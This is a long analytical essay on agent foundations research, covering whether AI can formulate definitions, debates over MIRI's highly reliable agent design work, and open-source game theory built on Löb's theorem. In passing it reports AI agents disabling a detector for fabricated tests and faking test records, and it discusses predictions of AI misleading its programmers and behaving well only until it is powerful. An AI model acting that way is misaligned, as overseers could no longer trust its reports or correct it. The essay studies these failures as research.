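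### Choosing what to prove

Much of agent foundations has not been stated as conjectures that could be handed over for proof. Take the choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill again, this time for a program whose code makes it take the $5. The problem is to say what it would have had if it had taken the $10. In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Since the program doesn't take the $10, a proof checker would accept a proof of "if it takes the $10, it has $10" and also a proof of "if it takes the $10, it has nothing".

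A theory of choice needs a kind of "if" that makes the first statement true and the second false. A commenter under *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* gave finding such an "if" as an example of an ill-defined problem. Before anyone can prove that it exists, someone has to list the properties it should have, which the commenter thought would take philosophical progress. The commenter also warned that making such problems precise enough to solve may remove whatever made them relevant to AI.

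In mathematics, the hard part is often finding the right definition. Bessis describes another theorem, on objects called Garside categories, as "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries are right. The proof of Löb's theorem has only seven short steps, but it depends on Gödel's idea of treating provability as a relation between numbers.

*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026) calls this kind of work reflexive because it turns something people do into a mathematical object. Gödel did this with proving. Alan Turing did it in 1936 with calculating, when he modeled the work of a clerk following a rulebook as what became the Turing machine. Researchers in agent foundations try to do the same with choosing, trusting and predicting oneself.

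Gangloff doubts that current AI can take this step. Systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve generate candidates and score them, but the problem they are given already determines what kind of thing a candidate is. Turing, by contrast, first had to see a clerk's routine as something mathematics could describe. Gangloff considers the reply that an AI could also score definitions by how many good theorems follow from them, but thinks this covers only the easier half of the task. Gangloff describes the explanation of why models fall short as a conjecture based on a pattern in their results.

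That pattern has since weakened. In August, Gangloff described the output of AI-assisted mathematics as largely constructions and counterexamples, but only 21% of OpenAI's October results were counterexamples. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which ran to 175,000 files, probably also needed many new intermediate definitions. Those definitions only had to help prove a statement that had been fixed since 1859, but a definition of trust between agents can't be tested that way.

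Direct evidence is scarce. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding the right definitions at least as important as proving conjectures, but had no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can do it. *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026) reports that, before the autumn, AI had solved three of 50 open problems chosen by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI said the solutions applied known techniques and introduced no new theory.

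One attempt at a test uses the Euler characteristic, which for a solid shape is the number of corners minus edges plus faces. It is 2 for both a cube (8 − 12 + 6) and a triangular pyramid (4 − 6 + 4). *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) describes a system meant to arrive at two definitions of this quantity by itself and relate them. Commercial language models did poorly on the similar task of noticing a more advanced concept in the same kind of data. But mathematicians chose the Euler characteristic because they already knew it was interesting, and the difficulty in agent foundations is that nobody knows which concepts will be interesting.

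AI can suggest questions. While Lionel Levine was writing a survey of mathematics for AI safety, Claude and GPT produced more than 100 pages of open problems, grouped into eight research agendas. But Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, thinks that deciding which questions matter will become central to mathematicians' work. Braverman argues that no machine can take over this task, however capable it is, because what matters to people is for people to decide. This is a good argument about pure mathematics, where a theorem may be worth having just because people enjoy it. In agent foundations, a definition also has to fit real systems, and Braverman's argument doesn't show that an AI couldn't become better than people at judging that fit.

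### AI at work on agent foundations

The most detailed account of using AI on agent foundations predates the autumn's results. *What comes with cheap math?*, apparently by Demski, describes a researcher's two months of work with Anson Berns and Claude on the project about trust between a human and an AI logical inductor. Claude tried to verify each result in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

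The researcher felt that the latest model had passed a tipping point and that they could now keep making progress, but wasn't confident that using it was faster than working by hand. Several times there were big gaps between what Claude had claimed and what Lean had verified. The researcher then spent weeks trying to understand results that already existed, a backlog the post calls "intellectual debt".

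Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the formal theorem matches the English explanation, that the explanation matches what the researcher had in mind, or that any of this matches reality. The project's model takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and ignores self-fulfilling predictions. If an AI predicted a bank run, for example, the prediction might cause the run. A proof that people can trust the AI's predictions would still be valid in the model, but it would leave out one way that trusting them could go badly. According to the post, AI makes it easier for people to fool themselves with mathematics, because an impressive model used to be some evidence that its author had thought hard about the subject.

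OpenAI's October results had a milder form of the same problem. Lean certificates covered 42% of them, but Leech and colleagues noted a few days later that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Experts can check this for a famous conjecture by comparing the formal statement with the original, but a question like "when should one agent trust another?" has no agreed original statement to compare with.

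### What people can leave until later

Researchers in agent foundations have good reason to postpone long struggles with well-defined lemmas, because in a few years anyone who needs such a lemma will probably be able to get it proved for less than the price of a laptop. The case for postponing work on definitions is weaker, because it assumes that AI will learn to choose good definitions before people depend on systems that need them.

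Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, is optimistic about the timing. AI became superhuman at research before it could act widely in the world on its own, so Snider thinks there may be a period when it can do safety research without being too dangerous to use. A commenter replied that this helps only if a lasting way to keep a superintelligence aligned exists, and suspected that none does. Agent foundations faces the same uncertainty, since there may be no sound theory of self-trust that fits real AI, though a proof of that would also be useful. No one knows how long the period for safety research would last, and forecasts that missed the Riemann proof by nine years are a poor guide.

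To use the period well, people would need to do some work before it began. Resolution's week of automated mathematics started with a researcher and AI agents drawing up a 112-page plan, which closely followed the existing literature. Agent foundations has no comparable literature for many of its questions. Someone would have to state those questions precisely enough for AI to work on, decide what would count as an answer, and find ways to check a proposed definition against real systems. Enough people would also need to be able to understand the answers. Training them takes years, and easier proofs do little to shorten that.

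People also have to trust the source of a definition more than the source of a proof. A proof checker can verify a theorem from an untrusted AI by checking every step, but it can't confirm that a definition of "trustworthy" picks out the systems that deserve trust. An AI that would benefit from a lax definition is a bad choice to write one unsupervised.

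## Can a theory that nobody builds from still explain or predict AI?

No AI company designs its systems from the theory that MIRI's researchers were looking for. According to premise 4 of the dilemma, the theory therefore has no bearing on those systems or the people they affect. The same inference would fail in biology. Nobody used the theory of evolution to build bacteria, yet it explains why overusing antibiotics leads to infections that antibiotics can't cure. But biologists had bacteria to study and a theory that fits them. Agent foundations would have to fit neural networks, which its early researchers mostly didn't have in mind, and its supporters disagree about how closely it needs to fit.

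### Four arguments for the same research

Defenders of highly reliable agent design (HRAD) often didn't make clear what they expected from it. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) sorts their reasons into four arguments.

The most modest claim, incidental utility, is that the research teaches people something useful about AI safety, even if other research would teach them more. For example, Wei Dai thought work on decision theory could help people understand AI failures caused by flawed decision procedures. An AI that always gives in to threats would have such a flaw, because people would have a reason to threaten it.

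Deconfusion is MIRI's word for making a concept clear enough to reason about without contradiction, even if no full theory follows. Infinity is a standard example. In a 1638 book, Galileo described a puzzle about whole numbers. Only some whole numbers are squares, so there seem to be more whole numbers than squares. But every whole number has its own square, so there seem to be equally many. Galileo concluded that words like "more" and "equal" don't apply to infinite collections. In the 1870s Georg Cantor resolved the puzzle by counting two collections as the same size if their members pair off exactly, and he could then prove that some infinite collections are larger than others. MIRI's researchers hoped to do something similar for agents and for reasoning about actions an agent won't take. Yudkowsky expected that the ideas eventually usable in a safe AI would have very simple cores, each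 taking about three paragraphs to explain, and that most of the clever mathematics around them wouldn't carry over.

Precise specification is more ambitious. It requires a theory exact enough that people could use it to build an agent from scratch and know how the agent reasons. A theory for prediction would let people work out roughly what any AI system will do, including a neural network that nobody understands.

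As Rice and Manheim describe them, deconfusion, precise specification and prediction each come with the further claim that nobody can align smarter-than-human AI without this research. Most critics of HRAD dispute claims like that. But even incidental benefit or harm from the research would be enough to refute premise 4. Dai stopped working on decision theory partly out of concern that it might speed up AI more than it helped make AI safe.

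### One system or every system

Demski was the first to point out the difference between precise specification and prediction. Let P(*x*) mean that people can understand and predict, to their satisfaction, how the AI system *x* will act. Precise specification needs a theory that makes this true of at least one advanced system, or ∃*x* P(*x*), while prediction needs a theory that makes it true of all of them, or ∀*x* P(*x*). Prediction is harder, just as an accountant needs much more skill to work out the finances of any company, however it keeps its books, than to set up one company with books that anyone can follow.

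A theory that yields one well-understood system helps only if somebody builds that system. According to Ngo (2026), in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, MIRI seems to have justified trying to build such a system itself by arguing that ordinary AI was probably impossible to align. A company doing this now would have to give up neural networks that already earn money in favour of a design that doesn't exist. Unless some developer is willing, premise 4 is close to true of theories that are useful only for building AI.

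A predictive theory doesn't depend on anyone's choice of design. John Wentworth, who has said that his research aims at such a theory, compares it to statistical mechanics. Physicists could in principle work out the behaviour of a gas from the quantum mechanics of its molecules, but a litre of air has more than 10²² of them. Statistical mechanics lets physicists ignore the individual molecules and predict that heating a sealed bottle of air from 300 to 330 kelvin will raise the pressure by 10%. Similarly, engineers know every number in a neural network but can't tell from those numbers how it will behave.

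No theory could predict every system, including programs written to defy predictions, but a useful theory only has to cover the kinds of AI that companies train, in situations where mistakes would matter. Ngo, who once worked at OpenAI and used to be sceptical of agent foundations, is now excited about it for a related reason, which is that developers might build a neural network without understanding intelligence and then use an understanding of intelligence to align it. The old choice between building AI from theory and managing without theory left out this possibility.

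### Momentum and fitness

Whether such a theory can exist depends partly on what intelligence is like. In 2018 Ngo coined the term "realism about rationality" for the view that intelligence is more like momentum than like biological fitness.

Momentum obeys exact laws. If a 2-kilogram ball moving at 3 metres per second hits a 1-kilogram ball at rest and sticks to it, they move off together at 2 metres per second, whatever they are made of. Fitness is real too, and biology makes little sense without it, but nobody can calculate it from a short list of an animal's traits. For example, dark wings hide a moth from birds on a sooty tree trunk but expose it on a clean one. To know the moth's fitness, a biologist would need to know almost everything about the moth and its habitat.

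Realists in this sense find it natural to look for an ideal decision theory, or for a simple framework that describes intelligence in general. Ngo was sceptical because intelligence is messy in people, animals and neural networks. Another sceptic observed that algorithms tend to get more complicated as they get better. The schoolbook way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*³ steps. Other methods take about *n*^2.8 or even *n*^2.4 steps, but they are much harder to describe. So even if an ideal reasoner were simple, a reasoner efficient enough to run might not be.

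Demski replied that rationality probably was closer to fitness, but that this mattered less than Ngo thought. Fitness is hard to measure, yet biologists still use evolutionary theory and have built further theories on it. Kin selection, for example, explains why evolution can favour an animal that helps a full sibling if the sibling gains more than twice as much fitness as the animal loses, because full siblings share half their genes by descent. For Demski, the important question was whether people could align advanced AI with high confidence while still so confused about agency. Demski was pessimistic about finishing a theory in time, but even more pessimistic about managing without one.

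Ngo later moved much closer to realism, and said so in a comment under Altair's *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025). In the discussion of *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026), a reply that is apparently Ngo's asks whether anyone before Newton would have expected physics to have laws as simple as force equals mass times acceleration. A subject looks messy until someone finds the theory, so its messiness is poor evidence that no theory exists. This is a good reason not to rule a theory out, but a weaker reason to expect one, because people remember Newton and forget the subjects in which nobody found simple laws. It also provides no estimate of how long the search will take.

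### From theory to machine in several steps

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought an imprecise theory could still be useful. He thought the problem was the number of steps between the theory and safer AI. If theorists learn something about ideal agents, machine-learning researchers have to use it to change their methods, and those methods have to make a later, more powerful AI safer. Rice and Manheim call such steps levels of indirection. If three steps each have a 70% chance of working, all three will work only about a third of the time.

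Programmers build on long chains of this kind every day. Someone who types *x* + *y* in Python doesn't need to think about the circuits that do the addition, because the rule for adding numbers is practically exact. If the rule were rough, they would have to keep checking the circuits. Shah thought that MIRI's theories would always be too imprecise to support more than one step, although he had little confidence in this. He compared MIRI to biologists who study reproductive fitness to find out how antidepressants work, when they would learn more by giving an antidepressant to an animal.

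Rice and Manheim define an imprecise theory as one that supports at most one step, so by definition imprecise theories can't support several. The disagreement is about which theories are imprecise. One participant pointed out that computers keep working when a few transistors fail, because their designers allow for some failures. Similarly, an inexact theory of agents could still support further steps if people knew how large its errors could be. Shah replied that theories of why neural networks cope with new data rarely give error limits tight enough to use. Google DeepMind's world-model theorem does give such a limit, and it applies to the finished agent without intermediate steps, but real systems don't fully meet its assumptions.

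Demski also thought that security needs a different kind of argument, one that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, just as a good lock shouldn't depend on an exact model of the burglar. Shah answered that the assumptions still have to be about the system people actually build, which is hard to ensure in advance. But he accepted that theory looks more attractive if people have to get something right the first time and can't learn from experiments. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how many warnings people will get.

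### What a sceptical funder concluded

In 2016 Open Philanthropy arranged the most thorough outside review of this research. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and gave them to four technical advisers, including Christiano, Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed some of the results. The reviewers found most of the work technically non-trivial but unimpressive, except for one paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. Open Philanthropy judged the total output comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

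The review had a significant gap because logical induction, one of the five results, wasn't written up yet. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed that result, based on a presentation, even though MIRI considered it more impressive than its earlier work. Open Philanthropy also described its judgement of the research direction as particularly tentative. It gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years that it had considered.

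In 2017 Dewey explained his doubts in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, after spending about 100 hours on the subject. He agreed with MIRI that AIXI and standard causal decision theory were unsatisfying, and that people should be very worried about advanced AI unless they had some description of it that gave them confidence. But he knew of no case where a complete description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The ideal might take too much computation to approximate, or an approximation might lose its good properties. Someone might describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff's ideal predictor and still learn nothing useful about how the network would fail.

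Few AI researchers had become strong advocates of HRAD, either. Dewey took this as evidence against HRAD, but not conclusive evidence, because few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory, which he thought was a significant advance in philosophy.

From this he estimated a 20% chance that HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned AI by the time advanced AI became possible, assuming that HRAD matured and people did little other alignment research. He lowered the estimate to about 10% when he allowed for a reasonable amount of other research, because he thought it would make HRAD unnecessary in about half the cases where it would otherwise have helped.

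His preferred alternative was to train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano. An AI needs only a vague understanding of people to guess that they don't want it to kill them. If it starts with a roughly correct idea of what they want, it will ask them when it's unsure and improve as a result. One commenter worried that this approach looked better than HRAD only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano replied that it was concrete enough to criticise, and that MIRI's idealised reasoners had reliability problems much like those of machine learning.

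Dewey still wanted somebody to fund HRAD because he thought even a 10% chance was valuable and expected other researchers and funders to neglect the work. He therefore rejected premise 4. He also doubted premise 2, that people will find whatever they need anyway.

Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, replied in the comments that MIRI didn't think every bug would be catastrophic. He thought a serious flaw would most likely mean that the AI didn't work. He worried about small early decisions that are very hard to undo, and gave an example from the programming language C. In the early 1970s its designers chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing its length at the start. If the zero is missing, a program can continue past the end of the text into other data, and attackers were still exploiting mistakes of this kind decades later. Soares expected basic theory to help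 in a general way with many different failures, much as probability theory helps people who design learning algorithms. He thought AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using.

### How the expectations turned out

| What Dewey expected in 2017 | What had happened by 2026 |
|---|---|
| HRAD's concepts probably wouldn't describe early advanced AI well | Mostly right: companies train and test neural networks without them |
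| Learning from people would be useful for early advanced AI | Right: language models learn from human writing and from people's ratings |
| Training could shape the reasoning itself, so that people endorse each step | Partly right: companies also reward solutions that pass an automatic check, whatever reasoning led to them |
| Some informative failures would appear before AI became extremely powerful | Right: for example, agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine disabled a detector for fabricated tests |
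| Most researchers and funders would neglect HRAD | Largely right: even MIRI closed its team |

Learning from people worked faster than almost anyone expected. Ngo cites an early experiment at OpenAI in which people preferred the answers of a model trained on human feedback to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models are better aligned on several measures, such as following their developers' written specifications, as Dewey might have hoped. But the improvement hasn't kept up with the rising stakes, and models still fail when people deliberately try to make them misbehave.

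The 2016 advisers also seem to have been right about the conditions under which HRAD would struggle. Within ten years, deep learning had produced systems that solve open problems in mathematics, and HRAD contributed little to that. Dewey's 20% and 10% are harder to check, because both assumed that HRAD would mature first, and it never did. The failures that worried MIRI most could still happen. Dewey was fairly sure that some would not appear in early systems, for example if an AI behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop doing so.

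### What became of the programme

In 2020 Soares announced that a major MIRI research effort had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) makes clear that he meant research directions that began in 2017, although people sometimes quote him as admitting that agent foundations had failed. MIRI described its new projects of 2017 as relying much more on hands-on programming, and work on agent foundations went on alongside them. In the announcement that quoted Soares, MIRI named two pieces of theory as its most interesting published research of 2020: Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing the boundary between an agent and its environment, and infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of how to reason when none of one's hypotheses describes the world exactly.

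The agent foundations team lasted until 2024. By then MIRI had made public communication and policy its top priority, because it had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI. At the end of June it parted ways with Garrabrant and the rest of the team. MIRI praised their work but explained that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected significant results soon enough, given how quickly AI was advancing. That judgement was about timing, and someone could share it and still think the theory would be extremely valuable if people had it. Demski still had no funding in August and had lost much of the year's research time to the closure and to applications (abramdemski, 2024, *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*).

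In 2026 the field has no central institution. Demski still works on trust between people and AI, and Wentworth on his own theory of agents. Altair was proving theorems about agents in 2025, after more than three years in the field. Researchers at Google and elsewhere have published related theorems on world models and self-prediction. Even people who contributed to the field disagree about what it's for. In August 2026 one of them, who helped discover an early result about programs that cooperate after reading each other's code, wrote that agent foundations is an extremely fun area of mathematics and philosophy with little connection to the AI that companies are developing now.

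### The missing bridge to real systems

Altair would like the theory to apply to real systems eventually, but doesn't think it needs experiments now. Altair studies powerful agents, which don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to build as a test. Altair thinks people already have plenty of information about agents but don't understand it. Altair compares this to computing, where Alan Turing worked out what computers can and can't do before anyone had built a modern one, and theorists of quantum computing did much the same.

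A long reply under the post argued that this overestimates the odds, because we remember the few pieces of pure mathematics that turned out to describe the world and not the far greater number that never did. The critic also said that theorists could study two kinds of agent today, people and existing AI systems. If a theory can't tell us anything about either, it's hard to see why anyone should trust it about the first really powerful AI, which will probably resemble existing systems in many ways. Another commenter complained of agent foundations' "persistent failure" to connect ideal models to real systems, and compared the field to string theory, which describes physics at energies that no experiment can reach.

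Altair answered that researchers constantly check their assumptions against reality, but that they have no finished theory to test yet and might need a few more years to get one. This is a fair explanation of why the theory isn't yet connected to practice, but a field with no prospect of success could give the same answer every year. The example of Turing also helps Altair less than it first seems. As another commenter noted, Turing's 1936 paper was meant to settle a question in pure mathematics, and its usefulness for building computers was a bonus. So a theory can become useful without a practical aim, but researchers can't count on usefulness just because they are aiming for it.

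One commenter had predicted that if language models approximate Solomonoff's ideal predictor, they should be fairly good at continuing sequences that randomly chosen programs produce, even without special training. The commenter reported that they apparently are, and added that Peter Bloem had shown that training on similar artificial data also makes a model better at predicting ordinary text. Here the theory came first, by about 60 years. But the commenter called the connection very loose, and it concerns learning rather than agents, since Solomonoff's predictor has no goals and makes no choices. Dewey's doubt also still applies, because nobody has used this description to predict how a language model will fail.

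### Did the theory come before the failures?

Soares listed more worrying predictions in his 2017 exchange with Dewey. An AI might find extreme solutions that its designers never considered. The measure it optimises might match what they want while the AI is weak, but not once it is strong. The AI might also have a reason to mislead its programmers if it can tell what they believe and expects false beliefs to help it.

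The prediction about measures is a version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. Suppose a company uses ratings to choose among a model's answers, and one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that fools the rater completely. If the company takes the top-rated of 10 answers, it will pick one with the trick about 1% of the time. If it takes the top-rated of 10,000, it almost certainly will, so the ratings are a good guide only when the search is small. But the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about the law in 1975, in work on monetary policy, and engineers had seen examples in computing long before MIRI's programme. One was the circuit that amplified radio signals instead of oscillating by itself, which Soares and Fallenstein cited in 2014. In 2017 Garrabrant usefully clarified this known problem by distinguishing four ways in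 which the law can operate, including lucky errors in the measurement and deliberate gaming.

Goal misgeneralisation is a better candidate. An AI misgeneralises its goal if it stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its designers meant it to learn. In 2019 Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three colleagues warned that training could produce a system whose goal matches the intended one only in the training environment. Two years later, Lauro Langosco and colleagues published an experiment in which they trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran skilfully past it to the end.

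The warning came before this experiment, so people knew what to look for. But machine-learning researchers already knew that an image classifier may learn to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. Hubinger and colleagues added the idea that the same thing could happen to the goals of a capable agent, and they reached it by careful argument about concepts, without a theorem about ideal agents. So the example supports deconfusion much better than it supports precise specification.

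Some agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine faked records of tests they hadn't run. That looks like the misleading of programmers that Soares described, although nobody showed that the agents had any idea of what the researchers believed. In any case, little of the credit for the forecasts on his list belongs to HRAD. Soares explained that MIRI chose its research problems with these expected failures in mind, so the forecasts came before the theory and helped to shape it. They are evidence that people who think hard about agents can foresee some of the ways AI will go wrong. To show that the mathematics can yield such predictions too, someone would have to use a theorem to derive a prediction that people who had never seen the theorem wouldn't expect, and then test it on real systems. Theorems about agents that reason about each other may be the best candidates, since anyone can now have language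 models play against copies of themselves.

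## Self-reference among many agents and its effects on society

An AI system that works alone can often do its job without reasoning about itself. This is harder when it interacts with other AI systems. A company's purchasing agent may negotiate with a supplier's agent that runs on the same model, and either company may publish its agent's code so that others will trust it. Each agent then has to predict something that is also predicting it. If theorems about self-reference matter to society at all, they should matter here, because the agents' decisions affect both the people they act for and others.

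### Programs that play the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two companies, A and B, play the prisoner's dilemma once, with these payoffs (A's first):

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, defecting gives A 1 more and B 2 less. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 2 each if both had cooperated.

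Open-source game theory is the study of games whose players can read each other's programs. In this version of the dilemma, each company submits a program, and each program receives the other's code before it moves. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, a set of submitted programs such that no player gains by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative example uses CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both companies submit CliqueBot, they earn 2 each. If one company switches to a program with different code, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the company that switched gets at most 1.

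So cooperation can be stable even if the companies play only once and nobody enforces a deal. But two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so the companies may still end up with the worse outcome. CliqueBot is also fragile, because both programs defect if one company adds a comment to its code or writes the program in another language.

### Cooperation by proof

FairBot is more flexible. It cooperates if it can prove, in a formal system T such as Peano Arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. If everything T proves about the programs is true, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate in return.

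It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do, since each seems to be waiting for the other to go first. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Andrew Critch (2016) recalls that he and the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he saw try to answer this question all got it wrong at first.

Both FairBots cooperate. Let A now be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. As before, □ means "T proves".

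1. Each FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. T can establish this from their code, so T proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. Let P be the statement "A and B".
3. Anyone with a proof of P can get a proof of A and a proof of B from it. T can prove this too, so T proves □P → □A and □P → □B.
4. From steps 1 and 3, T proves □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves P.
6. So T proves both A and B. Each FairBot can find a proof that the other will cooperate, and both do.

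The proof depends only on how each program responds to proofs, so the two programs can be in different languages and written by people who have never met. Löb's theorem was an obstacle for an agent trying to approve its successor, because the agent needed □P → P for actions it had not yet proved to be good. Here the programs' code makes □P → P provable, so the theorem gives them the proof of P they need.

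### Machines with limited time

Nobody could run this FairBot, because it will search forever for a proof of cooperation if its opponent always defects. Critch therefore studied a version that checks every possible proof of up to *k* characters and defects if it finds none. If *k* is 10, the program defects even against an opponent that always cooperates, because ten characters aren't enough to prove anything useful.

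The ordinary version of Löb's theorem doesn't settle what two of these programs do, because the proof it supplies might be longer than *k*. Critch proved a version for proofs of limited length. Write □ₙP for "T proves P in at most *n* characters", and let P(*k*) be a statement about programs with the limit *k*. Roughly, the theorem is:

If T proves that □_f(*k*) P(*k*) → P(*k*) for every *k*, then T proves P(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold.

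The length f(*k*) has to grow fast enough as *k* increases. If T can check proofs efficiently, f(*k*) only has to grow faster than the logarithm of *k*. For two FairBots, P(*k*) is "both programs cooperate" and f(*k*) can be *k*, which grows much faster than its logarithm.

The logarithm comes from the number of digits needed to write *k*. A single proof in T, of fixed length, shows that P(*k*) holds for every *k* above the threshold. Applying it to a particular *k* requires writing out that number, which takes about 20 binary digits for a million and 30 for a billion. So when the limit becomes a thousand times larger, the proof gets only slightly longer. Once the limit is large enough, the proof fits within it and both programs find it.

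Critch's result applies to programs that always stop. It also covers programs with different designs and limits, provided that each one cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will.

But these programs could take an extremely long time to finish. They try every string of characters in alphabetical order, and even with an alphabet of ten characters there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of length 100. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, point out that a program could start with the proof that two such programs cooperate, and finish in a fraction of a second. This shortcut is easiest when designers know roughly what kind of program theirs will meet.

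### Why the more trusting programs defect

Critch and colleagues call this limited FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and compare it with CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". If *k* is large enough, two DUPOCs cooperate with each other, while two CUPODs defect, even though CUPOD seems nicer and never defects against a program that cooperates with it. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do, around 95% expected them to defect.

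People tend to reason that two CUPODs must cooperate. Each program defects only if it proves that the other will defect, which the other does only if it proves that the first will defect, and so on. On this reasoning, a proof of defection would have to be infinitely long, so both searches for a proof must fail.

A proof does not have to go through this whole chain. Let P be "both programs defect". If there is a short proof of P, each program will find it and defect, which makes P true. T can prove this implication, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem, P has a short proof. Both programs find that proof and defect, so it doesn't matter what they would do if they found none.

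Two other programs in the paper each try to prove an "if … then" statement. CIMCIC cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates". DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, the other program defects".

| Program | What it tries to prove | What it does without a proof | What two copies do |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | The other cooperates | Defects | Both cooperate |
| CUPOD | The other defects | Cooperates | Both defect |
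| CIMCIC | If I cooperate, the other cooperates | Defects | Both cooperate |
| DIMCID | If I cooperate, the other defects | Cooperates | Both defect |

The results don't depend on complete certainty. Suppose each program cooperates 95% of the time once it has proved that the other cooperates at least 95% of the time. With a large enough limit, both will cooperate in at least 90% of their games.

Even experts can get these games wrong. Critch and colleagues asked readers what DIMCID does against a program that always cooperates. They marked the exercise as easy and answered that both programs cooperate, which is wrong. DIMCID defects if it finds a proof of the statement "if I cooperate, the other program defects". Since the opponent never defects, this statement is true only if DIMCID doesn't cooperate. So DIMCID is in effect searching for a proof that it will itself defect. By Löb's theorem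 such a proof exists, and DIMCID finds it and defects if its search limit is large enough.

### Companies that can read each other's rules

Critch and colleagues think that something similar could happen between human institutions, which can sometimes read each other's rules. Suppose two companies are working together, and each plans to continue unless it becomes convinced that the other will pull out (a CUPOD-like policy). When they open their records to each other, each learns that the other will pull out as soon as it expects its partner to do so. If both now expect a withdrawal, both withdraw, even though neither had any other reason to. If each company instead plans to commit once it knows that the other will (a DUPOC-like policy), opening the records can lead both to commit. Critch and colleagues therefore suggest that institutions that are about to reveal their rules should first consider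 moving from CUPOD-like policies to DUPOC-like ones.

A "cooperative affidavit" has also been sketched for two institutions that have inspected each other. It is a document predicting that both will cooperate. Members of each institution can read it, see that the other will cooperate, and follow their own policy of cooperating in that case. This is circular, but the prediction is correct if the policies are as described. The affidavit is not a contract and adds no means of enforcement.

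This is a much weaker argument than the theorems. Companies don't make decisions by searching for proofs, their written rules leave a lot out, and a new director can change a policy the day after an inspection. The affidavit also follows a simpler, self-referring proof of Löb's theorem that Critch and colleagues only conjectured to be possible. The idea would be hard to test on past events, too. Economists have explained some currency crises as self-fulfilling, but Paul Krugman, whom the paper quotes, warned that it is very difficult to tell these from crises that would have happened anyway. The theorems still give institutions good reason not to assume that more transparency always produces more trust.

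### Language models that read each other's programs

Language models can read and write code, so researchers can now study open-source games by experiment. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) first tested whether models understand programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The researchers gave models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each one would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time. It was right 84% of the time when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it wasn't just recognising famous strategies by name.

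They then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write Python programs to play against each other. Each program played ten rounds and received its opponent's code. Afterwards, the agents saw the results, read the opponent's program and wrote a new one. They did this ten times in each run. Some agents were told only to earn as much as possible, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

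The first programs often analysed the opponent's code during play, but later ones did this much less. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards simple variants of tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. Only about 10% of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program, so the agents were still responding to each other. But they now read each other's code mostly between games, when deciding what to write.

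Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report the programs' payoffs but not how often they cooperated. They also simulated populations in which the more successful kinds of agent became more common. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of non-deceptive agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In a more complicated game about collecting coins on a grid, agents that maximised their own payoff took over. The experiment involved no formal proofs, so it couldn't have produced FairBot's kind of cooperation.

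*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' programs, which avoids the search for a proof. This is much more practical, but a model can misread a program, and FairBot's guarantee against exploitation depends on never being wrong about the opponent.

### Deals, mediators and reputations

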